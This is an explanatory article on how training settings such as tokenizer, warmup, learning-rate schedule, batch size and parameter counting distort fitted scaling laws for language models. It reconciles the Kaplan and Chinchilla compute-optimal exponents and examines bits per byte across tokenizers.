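# Tokenizer, context length and optimiser settings as nuisance variables in language-model scaling studies

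## What does a scaling study fit, and when is a training setting a nuisance variable?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and a program called the tokenizer splits the text into them. Training feeds the network a long stream of tokens and adjusts its parameters, or numerical weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in text kept out of training. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the correct token.

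Larger networks trained on more text reach lower losses, but training them requires more compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Developers can rarely afford to train their largest model twice, so they run a scaling study first. They train many small models, fit a formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute, and extrapolate it to the large run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. They used the fits to choose the size of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

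Every run in such a study also needs a tokenizer, a context length, an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule. The context length is the number of tokens in each training sequence, which limits how many tokens the model can condition on. The optimiser is the algorithm that updates the weights, and the learning-rate schedule controls how the size of the updates changes during the run. These settings usually do not appear in the fitted formula, but they affect every data point used to fit it.

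### The loss formula and the best use of a compute budget

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. In principle it is the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms fall as parameters and data increase, and A and B set their scale. The form comes partly from theory, which suggested exponents of about one half for simpler cases, but the values are fitted to data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

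Those published values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, read 240 of the runs off a published scatter plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting routine had stopped before it converged, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to distort the data term by about 13 per cent at 10^11 tokens. Their refit is:

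L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Their B is five times the original 411, but the two values do not differ significantly because a change in β can offset most of a change in B. Each constant in such a fit therefore means little without the others.

Finding the best model for a given compute budget requires an estimate of the compute used by each training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that set the pattern for this work, estimates it from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The forward pass uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients used to update the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training therefore uses about 6N operations per token, and total compute is C = 6ND. This estimate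 omits a term that grows with context length, which Kaplan and colleagues thought negligible unless the context is very long relative to the network's width.

With C fixed, D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition for the minimum:

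α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So at the best split the two reducible costs are almost equal; their exact ratio is β to α. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The power β/(α+β) is the allocation exponent, a. It fixes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Substituting N* and D* back into the formula shows that both reducible terms fall at the same rate, so that

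L* − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The power αβ/(α+β) is the loss exponent for compute.

With the refitted constants, the formula gives an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's compute budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, close to what DeepMind trained. The predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Since the loss exponent is 0.178, ten times the compute would remove about a third of that reducible part, or 0.05 nats. Forecasters are extrapolating small differences on top of a large constant, so even a modest unnoticed shift in the loss can matter a lot.

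The exponent a is also less certain than the first reports suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this fit. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a = 0.513 with an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the fit with 115 points decoded from one of the original figures, and obtained a ≈ 0.50 with an interval of about 0.045. If a few hundred runs leave this much uncertainty, a single study would not detect a change of tokenizer or schedule that moved the exponent by 0.02.

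A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### The isoFLOP method

IsoFLOP curves give an estimate of a that does not depend on the whole formula being right. Each curve plots loss against model size for runs that all used the same compute.

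1. Choose a compute budget C.
2. Train models of several sizes, and give each one C/(6N) tokens, so that the larger models get less text.
3. Plot final loss against N. Small models lack capacity and large ones have had too little training, so the points form a valley. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as N*.
4. Repeat for other budgets, and fit a straight line through the minima on logarithmic axes. Its slope is a.

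Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, matching the length of the learning-rate schedule to each run. They found a = 0.49, with an interval of 0.462 to 0.534. A third method, which traced the lowest loss across whole training curves, gave 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.73 two years earlier.

The method relies on the formula near the minimum, where it works best. Far from the minimum, the formula predicts a loss that goes to infinity on both sides, whereas the alternative in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) levels off at a finite ceiling. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did badly on five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and left those runs out of their main fit.

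The method's weakness is that loss changes little with model size near the minimum. With the refitted constants and a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.015 nats higher. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed moved the loss by about 0.02. Fitting a parabola through many runs averages out some of that noise, but not the effect of a training setting that consistently favours models on one side of the minimum.

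### Scientific, nuisance and fixed settings

*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, divides an experiment's hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training starts) into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the experimenter must optimise separately for each value of the scientific ones for the comparison to be fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusions may hold only for that value. Google presents the playbook as the opinions of five practitioners, so the division is advice rather than theory.

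Whether a setting is a scientific or a nuisance variable can depend on the question. In a test of whether deeper networks do better, depth is the scientific variable and the learning rate is a nuisance variable, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture. In a test of two optimisers, the optimiser is the scientific variable, and each optimiser needs its own tuned learning rate.

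The term resembles "nuisance parameter" in statistics, which means an unknown quantity that doesn't interest the analyst in itself but must be accounted for to learn about something else. For example, someone who estimates a population's average height from a sample must also estimate how much heights vary to get the margin of error right. A training setting differs because the researcher chooses its value, and the best value may be different for every run, whereas a population has one true variance.

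In a scaling study, N and D are the scientific variables. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter in Google's sense, while the tokenizer and context length are normally fixed. All three are nuisance variables in the broader sense that matters to a forecaster, because they are not under study but can change the answer. Researchers therefore have to tune them, control them or average over them. Fixing a setting saves compute and is often reasonable, but it becomes risky when the best value changes with scale. Google's example is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its best strength typically depends on model size, so comparing sizes at a single strength is not very informative.

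Full tuning also has drawbacks. Ten trials for each point would turn a study of 400 runs into one of 4,000, and Google warns that tuning more nuisance hyperparameters raises the risk of tuning each of them badly. Kaplan and colleagues compromised by tuning learning rates and experimenting with schedules, but acknowledged that they might have neglected some other setting with an important effect on scaling, such as momentum or the scale of the initial weights.

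### Four things a setting can do to the fit

Whether a nuisance variable matters depends on where it enters the formula. The four cases have very different consequences for a forecast.

| What the setting does | Change in the formula | Best model size N* | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales or offsets the whole loss | E, A and B change by the same factor, or E alone changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
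| Acts as a constant factor on N or D | A or B changes | Moves by the same factor at every budget | Unchanged |
| Changes a true exponent | α or β changes | Moves by a factor that varies with compute | Changes |
| Is badly tuned by an amount that varies with scale | None, for well-tuned models | Appears to move | Appears to change |

Rescaling is the mildest effect a setting can have on the fit. If a setting multiplies every loss by 1.1, the lowest point of each isoFLOP curve stays at the same model size. Converting nats per token to bits per byte, which allows comparison between tokenizers, is such a rescaling when every run uses the same tokenizer. An offset, which adds the same amount to every loss, changes only the constant term E. Both can still distort forecasts of the loss itself. At Chinchilla's scale, an unnoticed offset of 0.05 nats is as large as the gain from ten times the compute.

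An offset in the loss distorts the fitted exponent more when the formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws of the form L = (N_c/N)^0.076, with no E. Adding a constant to such a loss bends the straight line on logarithmic axes, so the measured exponent changes even though the model's learning has not. Their exponent is also much smaller than the 0.35 of the later refit because it describes the fall of the total loss, while 0.35 describes the fall of the reducible part alone. With unlimited data, the refitted formula has a total-loss slope of about 0.11 at 10^8 parameters and 0.06 at 10^9, on either side of 0.076.

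A constant factor is what one would expect from a setting that simply makes training more efficient. Suppose that, under a better recipe, a model with N parameters performs like one with kN parameters under the old one. Then

A/(kN)^α = (A·k^(−α))/N^α

A factor k on N can be absorbed into A. The exponent a = β/(α+β) does not depend on A, so it stays the same, but N* is multiplied by k^(−α/(α+β)) at every budget. With the refitted constants, k = 2 makes the best model about 29 per cent smaller, whereas a factor of 2 on D makes it about 43 per cent larger. In both cases the best loss at budget C equals the old recipe's best loss at 2C, so the new recipe has a compute multiplier of 2 at every scale.

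Plots of loss against compute alone therefore cannot distinguish a factor on model size N from a factor on data D. Researchers have used such plots to compare Muon, a newer optimiser, with the standard AdamW, and *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out that this kind of fit collapses model size and data into one axis. That may not matter to a forecaster who cares only about the loss, but it matters to a developer who has to choose a model size.

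Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the algebra on the Chinchilla data in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They multiplied every recorded parameter count by constants from 0.001 to 1,000, refitting the formula each time. The fitted A changed to compensate and α barely moved, except at the two smallest constants, where the fit broke down. The best number of tokens per parameter changed but stayed flat as compute grew. They were studying miscounted parameters, not training settings, but a constant factor on N enters the formula in the same way whatever its cause.

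A change in a true exponent matters most, and it can be hard to detect at first. If β rises from 0.366 to 0.40 and nothing else changes, the allocation exponent moves from 0.51 to 0.53 and the loss exponent from 0.178 to 0.186, both within the noise of a typical study. After a thousandfold increase in compute, however, the reducible loss is about 5 per cent lower than it otherwise would be, which is equivalent to using roughly 1.35 times the compute. The advantage keeps growing with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues urged that future training methods try to raise both α and β.

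Uneven tuning can look like a changed exponent. Suppose that researchers choose a learning rate that suits their smallest models, and that it adds 0.02 nats to the loss for every doubling of model size. The law for well-tuned models is unchanged, but the larger models on each isoFLOP curve now have a higher loss, so the minimum shifts towards smaller models. The shift is greater at larger budgets, where the curve is flatter around its minimum. Between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs, with the refitted constants, the measured exponent a would drop from 0.51 to about 0.46. That drop is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates.

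The tilt can also go the other way. Schaeffer and colleagues stretched the recorded sizes so that large models appeared larger than they were and small ones smaller. The fitted α fell in inverse proportion to the stretch, which raises a. Bad tuning that makes large models perform like smaller ones, and small models like larger ones, changes the fit in the same way. So even if we know that a study undertuned its large models, we can't tell whether its exponent is too high or too low without knowing how the penalty varies with N and D. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every model's count also tilts the fit, because it changes small models' counts proportionally more. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction gave fitted α values from 0.199 to 0.481.

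Retuning separates the last two cases. If researchers tune the setting properly at every scale and the tilt disappears, the exponent had not changed.

### Kaplan and colleagues' assumption about tokenizers

The first large scaling study placed the tokenizer in the mildest of these categories. Kaplan and colleagues' first requirement for their formula for loss as a function of N and D was that it allow for a change of vocabulary or tokenization, which they expected "to rescale the loss by an overall factor".

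The loss is an average per token, so it depends partly on how much text the tokenizer puts in each token. If one tokenizer puts 10 per cent more text in each token than another, and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well with both, the loss per token is 10 per cent higher with the first.

In a pure power law, a constant factor on the loss changes only the scale constant. Multiplying L = (N_c/N)^0.076 by 1.1 multiplies N_c by 1.1^(1/0.076), or about 3.5. We can't learn much about language models from a constant this sensitive to the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N_c and its counterpart for data, D_c, have no fundamental meaning. Their summary table lists the scale constants separately from the exponents, in a column labelled "tokenization-dependent". Even with the same tokenizer, the value of D_c depended on the fit. It was 5.4 × 10^13 tokens in a fit to dataset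 size alone and 1.8 × 10^13 in a joint fit to model size and dataset size.

The exponents were therefore the part of the result that others could expect to carry over to their own models. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this across tokenizers, since they used a single vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for their training runs. The exponents carry over to a new tokenizer only if the change helps or hurts small and large models in the same proportion. A tokenizer whose benefit grew with model size would change the exponents too, and runs on one vocabulary could not reveal this.

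## How much of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws came from training settings?

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated very different exponents for how the best model size grows with training compute, C. The raw 2020 runs gave C^0.88, and a correction for batch size (the number of tokens processed between weight updates) lowered the exponent to the published 0.73. The 2022 estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.50. At 0.73, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the text, whereas at 0.50 both should grow about 3.2 times. The corrected 2020 law extrapolates to a best size of roughly 800 billion parameters for Chinchilla's training compute, but DeepMind chose 70 billion.

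The batch-size correction came from an existing theory of large-batch training, which holds that most of the extra tokens in a batch are wasted above a critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens per batch in most runs. From their own fit, they estimated the critical size at about 270,000 tokens when the loss is 4 nats and about 1.1 million when it is 3. They therefore estimated the compute each run would have needed with small batches, which is about a third of the actual compute at a loss of 4 and two thirds at a loss of 3. Since the correction shrinks the small runs most, it spreads the same model sizes over a wider range of compute, which lowers the slope of model size against compute.

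Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two laws directly by training two models with 10^21 FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size they derived from the 2020 work, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own estimate. The smaller model reached the lower loss, which favoured the later law. The comparison does not show why the earlier study went wrong, and a new study could repeat the mistake.

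### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 models all used the same schedule, in which the learning rate rose for 3,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at step 250,000, after about 131 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how a model would perform with less data by reading its loss partway through the run. The learning rate was still near its peak at that point, so the loss was higher than in a run whose decay ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these inflated losses made training on less data look worse than it is, and so contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

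"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) tested learning-rate decay schedules that lasted between 1 and 5 times as long as the training itself. Schedules more than 25 per cent longer than training clearly raised the loss. But a penalty that is the same for every model at a given budget does not change the scaling exponent.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) also attributes part of the disagreement to model size. Many of the 2020 runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the 2022 models had more than 500 million. The 2022 results showed a slight curve in the relation between compute and the lowest loss, so a line fitted to small models might give wrong predictions for larger ones.

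### Correcting the 2020 recipe one step at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting it. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on two datasets. OpenWebText2, with about 30 billion tokens, resembles the 2020 training text, and RefinedWeb, with about 600 billion tokens of general web text, resembles much of DeepMind's. They estimated the exponent by the isoFLOP method, using 12 compute budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, each double the last.

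The comparison starts from the 2020 batch size, schedule and method of counting parameters. Each later row of the table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the decay.

| Correction | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020 recipe) | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
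| Match warmup to model size | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match cosine decay to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Set learning rate, batch size and β2 by model size; no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The range across budgets, shown in the last column, narrows from a factor of almost 200 to almost no variation. An exponent of 0.5 implies a constant number of tokens per parameter.

Because results on the two datasets agree, the training text is also unlikely to explain the disagreement between the scaling laws. DeepSeek had earlier found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the data more than once, since the dataset is small for the compute those runs used.

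### The output layer

A language model ends with an output layer, a matrix that turns the network's final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Its number of parameters is the network's width times the vocabulary size, and the model uses all of these parameters in a multiplication for every token. The input embedding, which turns each token into a vector, has the same shape but is a table lookup, so it takes almost no compute.

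Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding and output layers out of the parameter count N. When they trained models of different depths nearly to convergence, the losses fell on a single line when plotted against non-embedding parameters, but scattered when the embeddings were included. Excluding the embeddings is a sensible way to measure a network's capacity. But they used the same N to calculate compute, C = 6ND, and so omitted the output layer's compute. Porian and colleagues suggest that this happened because the 2020 models may have used one matrix for both the embedding and output layers.

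Leaving the output layer out of the parameter count matters most for small models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that layer holds 93.5 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model and 8.4 per cent in the largest. At the same nominal budget, the 2020 method gives the smallest model about 16 times as many tokens as a full count would allow, and the largest only 1.09 times as many. The extra training makes small models look better than they are, mainly at low budgets, where they are candidates for the best size. The apparent best size is then too small at low budgets and about right at high ones, so the fitted line is too steep. Correcting the count lowers the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706 with no change to the training.

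The compute estimate 6ND omits a context-length term that comes from attention, the operation that compares each token with earlier ones. Including this term raised the effective size of every model by between 10 and 21 per cent, but the exponents hardly changed because the term's share is nearly constant across sizes.

### The fixed warmup

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. It keeps the first updates from destabilising the network, but the model learns slowly while it lasts. Under the 2020 recipe, every model had a warmup of 3,000 steps of 524,000 tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had designed the schedule for training to convergence, where warmup is about 1 per cent of the run.

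In a comparison at a fixed compute budget, the same warmup can take up the whole run. Suppose the budget is 10^17 FLOPs and the best ratio is 15 tokens per parameter, as in the final row of the table. The best model then has about 33 million parameters and trains on 500 million tokens. Under the 2020 recipe, that run stops when the learning rate is less than a third of the way to its peak, so the loss is poor. To finish the warmup within the budget, a model can have at most about 10.6 million parameters, which gives it 148 tokens per parameter. The model that looks best on the isoFLOP curve is therefore about a third of the right size, only because smaller models get more tokens and can finish the warmup.

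At 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs the best model has about 530 million parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens. Warmup takes up a fifth of that run and distorts the comparison much less. As before, the best size comes out too small at low budgets and roughly right at high ones. Porian and colleagues point out a sign of this in one of the 2020 paper's plots, where the best number of steps is close to or below 3,000 at many budgets.

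To fix this, they set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.602. The exact rule is not critical. They trained a model of 108 million parameters on about 2.1 billion tokens, with warmups ranging from a quarter of the parameter count to 16 times it. Warmups up to 8 times the parameter count gave losses within 0.02 nats of each other. The longest warmup, 1.7 billion tokens, was about as long as the 2020 one and raised the loss by a further 0.04 nats.

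### Decay, batch size and learning rate

The best runs in this range of compute never exceeded 10 billion tokens, so a decay planned for 131 billion had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent when they stopped. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that the 2020 comparisons had practically no decay. Porian and colleagues gave each combination of model and budget its own cosine schedule, ending at 1 per cent of the peak rate. This roughly doubled the compute the experiment needed, because a run with its own decay gives a loss at only one budget. The new schedules lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571, closing less than a third of the remaining gap to 0.50.

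The last correction is for batch size. With 524,000 tokens per batch, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps, too few to learn well. For the same compute, a smaller model trains on more tokens and so takes more steps, so the models that perform best at low compute budgets are again too small.

Porian and colleagues ran 642 tuning runs on models of up to 221 million parameters and used them to set the learning rate and batch size for every model. The batch size grew from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. They also had to tune β2, which controls how many past steps the AdamW optimiser averages over when it estimates the typical size of the gradients, because small batches give noisy gradients that need a longer average. With these settings, the exponent was 0.497, and the best model size at Chinchilla's budget was within 15 per cent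 of Chinchilla's actual size.

These final runs reached the 2022 exponent with a constant learning rate after warmup, so decay is not necessary to get it. The previous step had already found that adding decay is not sufficient. Together, the two results are strong evidence against decay as the main cause of the gap, although decay does lower the loss itself. The word "schedule" can also cover warmup, and the length of the warmup did matter. But Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their test, and later researchers took them to mean decay.

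Roughly three fifths of the gap from the raw 2020 exponent came from training settings, and two fifths came from how compute was counted. The exponent fell by 0.338 in all. Counting the output layer accounts for 0.129 of that, matching the warmup for 0.104, and tuning the batch size, learning rate and β2 for 0.105, measured from the run without decay.

One check suggests that the order of the corrections has little effect on their shares. With a tuned optimiser, but with the long warmup and the uncounted output layer put back, the exponent was 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers it by 0.118 when it comes first, about the same as when it comes last. The result is also close to the published 0.73, so the theoretical batch-size correction of 2020 had roughly the same effect as real tuning. If the gap is measured from 0.73 rather than 0.88, only warmup and the counting of the output layer remain to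 explain it, and counting probably accounts for a little over half.

### Embedding parameters at small scale

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a simpler conclusion by calculating what exponent the Chinchilla formula would produce if an analyst counted only non-embedding parameters and looked at models as small as those of 2020.

They first worked out how the embeddings grow. If a model's width stays at about 40 times its depth, its non-embedding parameters N grow as the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to it. The total is then

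N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where ω is proportional to the vocabulary size. The models in the Chinchilla study, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fit this with ω ≈ 47,500, so embeddings make up half the total when N is about 10 million. For the same shape of network, the halfway point is about 20 million with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and about 160 million with one of 200,000. A study that uses a large vocabulary therefore has to be more careful about what it counts.

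Pearce and Song put this total into the Chinchilla formula and solved for the best N at each non-embedding budget, which no longer gives a power law. With the refitted constants, the local exponent is β/(β + α/3), or 0.76, for very small models. It climbs to nearly 1 at around 2 million parameters, then declines towards 0.51. They simulated 20 models spanning the 2020 range, from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, and fitted one straight line, which had a slope of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

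The same approach explains most of the disagreement over how loss falls with compute. The 2020 exponent for total loss was 0.057, while the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 0.178 for reducible loss. Pearce and Song got 0.069 when they fitted a formula with no irreducible-loss term to their simulated losses, again counting only non-embedding compute.

They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters in total and obtained 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. They also compared training methods, counting all parameters each time:

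| Training method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| One learning rate for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best learning rate, one cosine decay per model (as in 2020) | 0.46 |
| Best learning rate, separate decays for several budgets (as in 2022) | 0.49 |

Switching from the 2020 method to the 2022 method raised the exponent slightly, but should have lowered it if the decay explanation were correct. Differences of 0.03 among five tiny models are weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with the conclusion of Porian and colleagues that decay matters little and a badly chosen learning rate matters more. An exponent of 0.49 at under 5 million parameters also weakens the other 2022 suggestion, that small models are inherently misleading.

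Pearce and Song get from 0.50 to the published 0.73 by changing only how embeddings are counted, whereas Porian and colleagues also need the long warmup. At least one account must be incomplete. The long warmup certainly affected the 2020 runs, so if counting alone gives 0.74 to 0.78, the published figure should have been higher still. Pearce and Song's simulation assumes that a formula fitted to models of at least 70 million parameters still holds for a model of 790 parameters. Porian and colleagues trained real models with compute budgets about a thousand times larger, close to those of 2020, so their estimate of how much each cause contributed deserves more weight. Pearce and Song themselves call the two sets of findings complementary and present the counting of embeddings as the primary cause.

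Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters, because embeddings hold learned information about language. Porian and colleagues count the output layer but leave out the input embedding, which needs almost no compute. The two counts are nearly the same when one matrix serves as both input embedding and output layer. When the matrices are separate, the total overstates the compute of a small model, so Porian and colleagues' count is the better basis for a compute budget. Published studies follow both conventions, so an exponent from one paper is not comparable with an exponent from another until the reader has checked what N means in each.

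A more recent experiment supports the point about counting embedding parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers with only two layers and a context length of 100, at six widths from 64 to 2,048. With embeddings included in the parameter count, the exponents for model size and data were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.94. Without them, the exponents were 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for data. Under C = 6ND the two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.13, so 0.742 is only a rough figure.

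Barkeshli and colleagues got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, though they suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper networks. Their design exaggerates the effect of how parameters are counted, because with two layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000, even the widest model has roughly half its parameters in the embeddings. The experiment is good evidence that counting can produce the whole gap in shallow models, but it gives little indication of how much counting contributed in 2020.

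### Limits of the reproduction

Porian and colleagues tuned their optimiser settings only for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, about the optimal ratio under the 2022 law. This could have biased their results toward that ratio, because models trained at other ratios used settings chosen for a different length of run.

"Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models" used its existing tuning runs to estimate how much each model would have gained from ideal settings at each ratio of tokens to parameters. The gain was under 0.01 nats for models above 15 million parameters at ratios above 10. Correcting for it moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from the 2020 value. This is reassuring, but the check stops at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, a sixteenth of the paper's largest budget, and assumes that the losses from imperfect settings are symmetrical around 20 tokens per parameter.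 The interval of 0.49 to 0.50 around the final exponent is therefore too narrow, and an uncertainty of about 0.03 is more realistic. Compute grows about 23,000-fold between the paper's largest budget and Chinchilla's, so a difference of 0.03 in the exponent changes the predicted model size by about 35 per cent.

Their experiments were also on the scale of the 2020 study, far below the largest runs of 2022, and every fault they found shrinks as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the network. Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of about 0.61 at 100 million non-embedding parameters and 0.54 at a billion. A warmup of 1.57 billion tokens is about 0.1 per cent of Chinchilla's training run. Sensitivity to the learning rate and batch size also declines. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets,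 but by very little at the largest. The 2020 settings would therefore do little harm in a large training run, but they distorted the small runs, which set the slope of the fitted line.

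## Does the tokenizer change the fitted law?

Kaplan and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a new tokenizer would multiply every loss by the same factor and leave the exponents unchanged. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 1,308 models with different tokenizers, and their results support only part of this assumption. The best split of compute between model size and text follows nearly the same rule for every tokenizer when text is measured in bytes. But the loss does not change by a constant factor, and the tokenizer that does best on a small compute budget may not do best on a large one.

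### Vocabulary size and compression rate

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text; an unaccented English letter takes one byte. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. For example, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". It stops when the list of symbols, called the vocabulary, reaches a size chosen by the developer. GPT-2's vocabulary size was about 50,000, and Llama 3's is 128,000.

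Vocabulary size V sets the size of the model's output layer. The compression rate T is the average number of bytes per token, and it sets how many tokens the model must process to read a given text. A larger vocabulary gives longer tokens, but the returns diminish quickly. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, trained BPE tokenizers with about 1,000 to 1 million tokens and fitted the number of tokens per character:

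f(V) = 0.0064·(ln V)² − 0.1581·ln V + 1.2047

By this formula, tokens average about 3.0 characters with a vocabulary of 4,096 and about 4.3 with a vocabulary of 96,256. Getting much beyond that takes a different algorithm, such as SuperBPE, which allows merges across spaces so that a token can hold several words.

### Bits per byte

Bits per byte corrects the loss for the amount of text in each token by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens:

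bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) / (0.693 × T)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Limisiewicz and colleagues reported bits per byte for the best models they trained with 10^20 FLOPs. Multiplying those values by 0.693 and by the average number of bytes per token gives the approximate loss per token in nats.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Nats per token | Bits per byte |
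|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.052 |
| BPE (Llama 3) | 4.57 | 3.00 | 0.946 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 4.07 | 0.953 |

The character model is the worst of the three in bits per byte, although it looks four times better than the BPE model in loss per token.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers call it tokenizer-independent. An untrained model gives each of the V tokens about the same probability, so its loss is about log₂V bits per token, or log₂V / T bits per byte, where T is the average number of bytes per token. With a byte-level tokenizer, that is 8 bits per byte. As the vocabulary grows, T rises quickly at first and then slowly, while log₂V keeps rising, so bits per byte falls and then rises. On English web text, it reached a minimum of 3.24 at a vocabulary of about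 24,000 and rose to 3.93 at about a million. The drop below 8 bits comes from the BPE tokenizer, which has learned to encode common strings as single tokens.

Bits per byte measures how well a tokenizer and a model together predict text. It is a reasonable quantity for a scaling law to forecast but a weak guide to benchmark scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 tokenizers, each of which another researcher had used to train the same 24-layer network on the same documents. The strongest correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the score on that benchmark was −0.30, for school mathematics problems. Bits per byte therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in those scores.

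### About 60 bytes per parameter

Ordinary tokenizers tie the compression rate to the vocabulary size, and therefore to the compute the output layer needs. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this with the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads bytes directly. A small encoder groups the bytes into segments, a large transformer processes the segments, and a small decoder predicts single bytes from the result. A new segment starts wherever the next byte is hard to predict, so changing this difficulty threshold changes the average segment length without changing the number of parameters.

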